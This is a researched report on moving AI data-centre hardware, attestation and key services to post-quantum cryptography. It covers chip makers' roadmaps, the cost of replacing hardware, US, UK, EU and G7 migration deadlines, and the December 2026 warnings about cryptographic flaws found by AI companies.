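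The open-source alternatives also need work. According to Savage, the Trustee key service signs its tokens with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve method, and replacing it is on hold until there are standards for the token format. Keylime needs changes to its client, its verifier and the agent that runs on the server.

The larger certificates and signatures would hardly affect users because, according to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual requests.

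A key service will have to accept both old and new reports for years. It can limit the risk by setting a rule for each model. For example, it could require a post-quantum report before releasing the key to a model trained on patient records, but accept an elliptic-curve report for a model that will soon be obsolete.

### What the chip makers have promised

In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) claims to be the first processor maker to build post-quantum protection into its chips. It introduced quantum-resistant memory encryption and microcode authentication in laptop and desktop chips in 2023 and in Xeon 6 server chips in 2024. Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions.

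The memory encryption is the less important half of that claim, since even the older 128-bit keys would survive a quantum attack. The new microcode check closes a real weakness, but microcode is only one of the layers a TEE depends on, and Intel's roadmap doesn't mention the keys that sign TDX attestation reports.

Intel says its work on firmware signatures is nearly complete and promises post-quantum methods "across the full stack" in all new platforms by 2030. Intel's *Securing the Future* repeats that date. Savage reported that an Intel keynote in June 2026 gave 2029 for all the company's products. The two dates may mean almost the same thing, but the written promise of 2030, which covers only new platforms, is safer to plan around.

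AMD lists an integrated Caliptra root of trust and "LMS only" post-quantum support for its EPYC 9006 processors. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports that the root of trust also uses 4,096-bit RSA. The first servers with these chips were due in the last quarter of 2026 and a second group in the first half of 2027.

AMD doesn't say what LMS signs, but it is probably firmware, because LMS is badly suited to attestation. AMD's wording suggests a 1.x version of Caliptra, since ML-DSA firmware signatures arrived with 2.0. If so, a customer buying an EPYC 9006 server today gets a safer start-up but still relies on elliptic curves for attestation. As of June, Savage had found no public AMD timetable for a post-quantum root of trust.

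He found no date for NVIDIA's confidential computing either. NVIDIA's account of Blackwell's security doesn't mention post-quantum cryptography. The company helped found Caliptra, so it has a design available, but that doesn't commit it to using the design by any date. This is the most serious gap for AI, because a large model's weights are on graphics chips for most of the time they are in use.

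### Must today's hardware go within four years?

Savage told a conference audience in June 2026 that all current confidential-computing hardware "must be replaced within 2-4 years", or between mid-2028 and mid-2030. He expects a code-breaking quantum computer by about 2030 and says most estimates now agree. The experts Mosca and Piani surveyed were much less sure. His range also fits an NSA deadline at the end of 2030, but the deadline applies only to US national security systems.

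He limits the claim to parts that software or firmware can't update, but he includes AMD's and Intel's attestation keys without showing that an update couldn't replace them. His argument is stronger for the ROM code and for TPM keys and certificates burned in at the factory.

The lower end of his range is unrealistic because the replacements won't exist in time. Intel's earliest date for a full set of post-quantum products is 2029, so a company that replaced its Intel servers in 2028 might have to do it again a few years later.

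Replacing the chips would cost AI data centres an enormous amount. Each NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 graphics chips and 36 processors, and its confidential computing covers all of them, according to VentureBeat. A site with 1,000 racks would have 108,000 chips to replace. NVIDIA has this system in full production, so data centres are already installing these chips in large numbers.

If a company normally keeps its servers for five years, a rack installed in December 2026 would run until the end of 2031, and one installed in December 2029 until the end of 2034. A mid-2030 deadline would cut the first rack's life by a year and a half and the second's by four and a half years. Savage warns of shortages and higher prices. This is plausible, since StorageReview reports that demand for AMD's best server chips already exceeds supply.

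However, the company wouldn't have to scrap the old chips. Attestation matters most when the owner of a model or a prompt doesn't trust whoever runs the server. A company training a model in its own building can keep using old chips. So can a service that runs a model with public weights, if its users don't need to hide their prompts from the operator. Savage's upper limit is about right for US national security systems. Other companies need to move their sensitive work off the old chips before anyone can forge attestation reports, and that could be well after 2030.

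### Protecting the chips already in use

New software can protect the delivery of a model's key on today's chips. In the NIST example, the program would use an ML-KEM key pair instead of an RSA one.

This doesn't stop an attacker who can forge attestation. The key service accepts the ML-KEM key only because the chip's report has a valid elliptic-curve signature. If an attacker forged the report, the post-quantum encryption would still work, but the service would be encrypting secrets for the attacker.

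Using the old signature only once reduces reliance on it. Caliptra has a similar procedure for customers who worry that someone copied a chip's secret before delivery. The customer has the chip burn fresh random data into spare fuses, which gives the chip a second identity key. The customer records the matching public key while installing the server, then rejects any other identity signed with the factory key.

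A TEE program could do something similar by creating an ML-DSA key pair now and having the key service record the public key after checking an ordinary attestation report. The program would then sign all its later requests with ML-DSA. If the key service had stopped registering new keys on the basis of elliptic-curve reports by 2035, an attacker who learned to forge those reports that year could not use them to register a key.

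The program would need to save its private key in a form that only the same program on the same chip could decrypt, or it would lose the key at every restart. The registered key would also prove only that the program was genuine when it registered. New servers and new versions of the program would have to register again, so this method is better suited to servers that a company keeps for years than to ones it rents by the hour. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit elliptic curves, registration through Intel's current certificates may already be unsafe.

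Another option is a separate security chip on the server's circuit board. Microchip sells one, the TS1800, that supports secure start-up and attestation with post-quantum methods. It could check an old processor's firmware with LMS or ML-DSA before the processor runs it, which would help against an attacker who can forge RSA signatures but has no physical access to the server. It is much weaker against a dishonest operator. According to the Caliptra specification, a reasonably skilled person with physical access can bypass a separate chip's checks by tampering with its connections.

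## Official deadlines and the dispute over pace

Most official timetables call for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography between 2030 and 2035. Few bind an AI company directly, and none sets a date for protecting a private user's conversation with a chatbot. In December 2026 the US government asked everyone to move faster, partly because of discoveries it won't describe.

### The dates and who they bind

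The strictest rules cover US national security systems, which the NSA (2022) described as networks that contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work. The agency announced its CNSA 2.0 algorithm suite that year and aimed for full implementation by 2035 (Nextgov, 2022, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*). The first firm date is January 1, 2027, when new purchases for these systems must start using quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

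Outside the United States, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its timetable in March 2025, and EU governments agreed on theirs that June. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which works on security in the financial sector, followed with its own in January 2026. All three timetables are non-binding advice.

| Source | Who it covers | What should change | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
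| CNSA 2.0 | Buyers and vendors of US national security systems | New purchases use the suite | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, with exceptions |
| CNSA 2.0 | Operators of those systems | Equipment that can't support the suite goes, then all systems use it | End of 2030, then end of 2031 | Yes, with exceptions |
| Executive order, June 22, 2026 | Federal agencies' high value assets and high impact systems | Key exchange, then signatures | End of 2030, then end of 2031 | Yes, through budget office guidance |
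| Same order | "Covered contractors" | Compliance with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | End of 2030 | Not until a rule is final |
| NIST's transition plan | Federal agencies and their suppliers | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves, then disallows them | After 2030, then after 2035 | For federal use, once final |
| UK NCSC | British organisations | Inventory and plan, then the most important systems, then everything | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | No |
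| EU roadmap | Member states | First national steps, then high-risk uses, then medium-risk uses | End of 2026, 2030 and 2035 | No |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Financial firms and authorities | Critical systems, then the rest | 2030 to 2032, then 2035 | No |
| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems | Migration to post-quantum cryptography | 2029 | Own targets |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | Migration to post-quantum cryptography | First half of 2027 | Own plans |

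An agency may keep using a deprecated method if it accepts the risk, but it may not use a disallowed one. In the 2024 draft of NIST's plan, the 2030 deprecation applied to RSA-2048 and other methods of similar strength, while RSA-3072 and 256-bit curves had only the 2035 cutoff. These dates will probably change soon. Soghoian reports that NIST promised on December 3 to release a more aggressive timeline.

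### What the executive order requires

Press accounts of the June order disagree about its deadline. Otto writes that it moved the date for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give the 2030 and 2031 dates correctly but add that agencies have until 2035 to finish. The order's text (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention 2035, which was a goal in a 2022 presidential memorandum. The 2030 date for agencies applies only to key exchange in two classes of system.

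The first class is high value assets, meaning information or systems the government has formally designated as such. The second is high impact systems, where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do severe damage. A system needs a "high" rating on only one of the three, so a database of patient records could qualify on confidentiality alone. The order sets no deadline for an agency's other systems and leaves national security systems to the NSA.

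The deadlines reach agencies through guidance that the order directed the White House budget office to issue by September 20, 2026. The order also makes the work subject to available funding and does not give anyone a right to sue over a missed deadline.

Signatures get an extra year, which makes sense if only a future quantum computer could forge them. But if Valsorda is right that ordinary computers may already threaten 256-bit elliptic curves, forgery could start well before 2031.

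Two smaller provisions could be useful to AI companies. NIST must speed up its programme for validating cryptographic modules, the tested software and hardware that agencies rely on. By March 19, 2027, CISA must publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of a product's cryptography that software can check automatically. A company renting servers could ask for one to find out whether the servers' start-up checks still depend on RSA.

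### Which duties reach an AI company

The duties of the medical company in the earlier example would depend on the customer. If it sold its model for use on a classified network, the sale would fall under CNSA 2.0 from January. According to Stern, the suite requires ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. The hybrid that most browsers use contains only ML-KEM-768, so the company would need a separate configuration for this customer.

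Attestation would be a bigger problem. None of the main chip makers has named a processor that will sign its attestation reports with a post-quantum method. A buyer who wanted a TEE in January would presumably need an exception or have to rely on guards and locked rooms instead.

A federal hospital that used the model in a high-impact system would need post-quantum key exchange with the company's servers by the end of 2030, and would presumably write that requirement into the contract. A government office that used the same model to draft routine letters might have no deadline.

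Contractors could soon face a broader duty. The order directed the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose a rule for "covered contractors" by December 19, 2026, but didn't define that term. The rule could apply to a contractor's whole business or only to the systems that handle government data. For an AI company, the rule's scope matters more than the date, because one gateway and one key service may handle every customer's traffic. The proposal must go through public comment before it can bind anyone.

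Agencies have until the end of 2031 to replace signatures, but the order gives contractors until the end of 2030 to meet all of NIST's applicable standards. Unless the final rule sets a later date for signatures, contractors would have to replace theirs a year before the agencies they work for.

Cloud providers sell to the same agencies and face the same rules. An AI company that rents from them may benefit when they upgrade their key services, even if it has no government customers. But some providers run separate data centres for government work, and an upgrade there may take time to reach their other customers.

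The US deadlines don't cover a private person's questions to a consumer chatbot, or the weights of a model that its developer runs only for private customers. Under the order, owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, get help with planning but have no deadline. The EU's data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk but doesn't name an algorithm. So the companies' own targets matter more than the official ones for health conversations, which are among the data that most need protecting now.

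### Who signed what in December

US agencies and technology companies issued three statements on December 2, 2026. The NSA issued the first alone, advising owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited the existing concern about quantum computers and recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the agency didn't specify which systems were affected. She quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning "quite rare".

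The advisory published alongside it lists six steps, which gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, sets out. Operators should:

1. find out where they use cryptography
2. move to TLS 1.3 with approved settings
3. set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust
4. replace certificates and the keys that sign code
5. update software and firmware
6. decide what to do about equipment they can't upgrade, and watch for weak cryptography that remains in use

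R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) finds a "strange tension" between the advisory's urgent call and its list of actions, which begins with an inventory. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because an organisation can't replace keys it doesn't know about. But an inventory can take a large organisation many months, so "immediately" makes more sense as a time to start than as a deadline for finishing.

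According to Matishak and Martin, the advisory also tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government doesn't currently approve for these systems, including some that websites and software makers use widely. For systems that can't change yet, it suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

That suggestion is weak evidence about what the secret discoveries are. The NSA (2024) had already ruled out larger RSA keys as a defense against quantum computers, so the stopgap makes sense mainly against an attack by ordinary computers, which fits Valsorda's inference. But 3,072 bits was already the minimum in the agency's earlier suite, so the advice may just repeat an old rule.

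In the summary Tsai quotes, Valsorda says that P-384 might also be fine for now. By that standard, the P-384 keys that sign AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation reports would be acceptable temporarily, but Intel's P-256 keys would not.

The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director signed the second statement. In the text on the NSA's website, they say that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. They consulted the companies concerned in reaching this assessment. The wording does not rule out a threat to a few valuable targets, which would match the British official Ollie Whitehouse's remark that exploiting the discovery would remain a matter for national security agencies.

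The third statement came from Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They supported the government's "guidance", and in the copy on Anthropic's website that word links to the three agencies' joint statement, not to the NSA's advisory. The companies therefore backed a faster move to NIST's standards but did not endorse the stricter CNSA 2.0 suite or the NSA's list of methods to remove.

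NIST signed none of the three. A day later, it issued its own statement telling organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince then backed away from this advice and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. His first message went further than those guidelines, which treat larger RSA keys as an acceptable stopgap.

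### The case for moving fast

People who want a faster migration point first to falling estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to carry out an attack. A timetable that ends in 2035 was set when such a machine looked much harder to build.

The estimates are only calculations, and nobody has built a machine anywhere near that size. That is a good reason not to panic about 2027, but it does little to justify waiting until 2035, because the experts whom Mosca and Piani surveyed put the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at 28% to 49%. An organisation that finishes in 2035 therefore accepts a substantial risk that such a machine will be built first. If its data must stay secret for years afterwards, Mosca's inequality implies that it should finish even earlier.

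The second argument is the NSA's warning that buying hardware without quantum-resistant protection could create lasting weaknesses and force owners into expensive replacements. Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted by gHale, singles out the advisory's points on firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because owners will have to replace such equipment rather than patch it.

For AI servers, this supports buying carefully more than buying quickly, because the processors a company would need don't exist yet. The company can follow Skelly's advice and ask every supplier for a written post-quantum roadmap. It could also choose shorter leases for the servers that will hold its most sensitive models.

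The third argument, based on the secret discoveries, is the hardest to judge. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still advise businesses to move quickly. Soghoian reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, calls the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

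As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Outsiders therefore can't check either the warning or the reassurance, and the lack of public evidence isn't very reassuring.

The companies' actions are more informative than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI each know about at least one of the flaws, and they cut their own migration plans from several years to about six months. That change takes engineering time they could use for products. They may partly want to set an example, but the shorter schedule is still better evidence of urgency than Prince's posts.

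### The case for a measured pace

In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues that the NSA's threat model "is probably not your threat model". The agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while Bellovin doesn't much care whether someone can read his Amazon purchases in 75 years.

His argument holds for purchases and for much of what people type into chatbots. But it fails for a large AI service, because some chatbot messages, such as health questions, stay sensitive for decades.

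Bellovin also recalls that the NSA has changed its advice before. In 2005 it urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who hadn't yet moved not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. If Valsorda is right, an organisation that ignored the 2005 advice and now uses 3,072-bit RSA is safer for the moment than one that moved to P-256. This history is a strong reason to build systems whose algorithms are easy to change.

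Soghoian's main worry is an upgrade on the scale of Y2K without the years of planning and testing. He says a rushed migration will cost far more and could take down important systems, and cites a recent outage at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, as a warning.

The scale of the work supports him. Shachar Hirshberg, the head of a security company, told gHale that 95% of the certificates his firm sees among its customers use RSA-2048, which falls short even of the NSA's 3,072-bit stopgap, and that none are post-quantum. Hirshberg sells security services and his customers may not be typical, but any organization with a similar mix has to replace nearly every certificate, probably under pressure.

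The risk of moving quickly depends on what is changing. A server can offer hybrid key exchange to everyone and fall back to the old method when a connection fails, so mistakes are easy to undo. Removing old signatures is much riskier, because a device that missed the update may reject all later ones. Organisations can therefore move quickly on key exchange and still take their time testing signatures. Starting late makes a rushed migration more likely, because waiting doesn't delay the development of quantum computers.

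Others would rather wait because the new algorithms are under review after the quantum attack on structured lattices. Hybrid key exchange addresses most of this concern for connections, since adding ML-KEM to an elliptic-curve exchange shouldn't make them easier to break.

The objection is stronger for hardware. A chip maker that puts one algorithm into read-only memory today can't change it later. The NSA accounts for this by advising buyers to look for enough processing power and memory to run future algorithms.

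The NCSC's position falls between the two camps. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, responded to the NSA's advisory by telling organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up their migration. For most other users and systems, he recommended improving general security and taking "a measured approach". A company that stores millions of people's medical questions belongs in the first group. A dentist's office that uses the company's service will get most of its post-quantum encryption through ordinary software updates, and stolen passwords are a greater danger to it this year than quantum computers.
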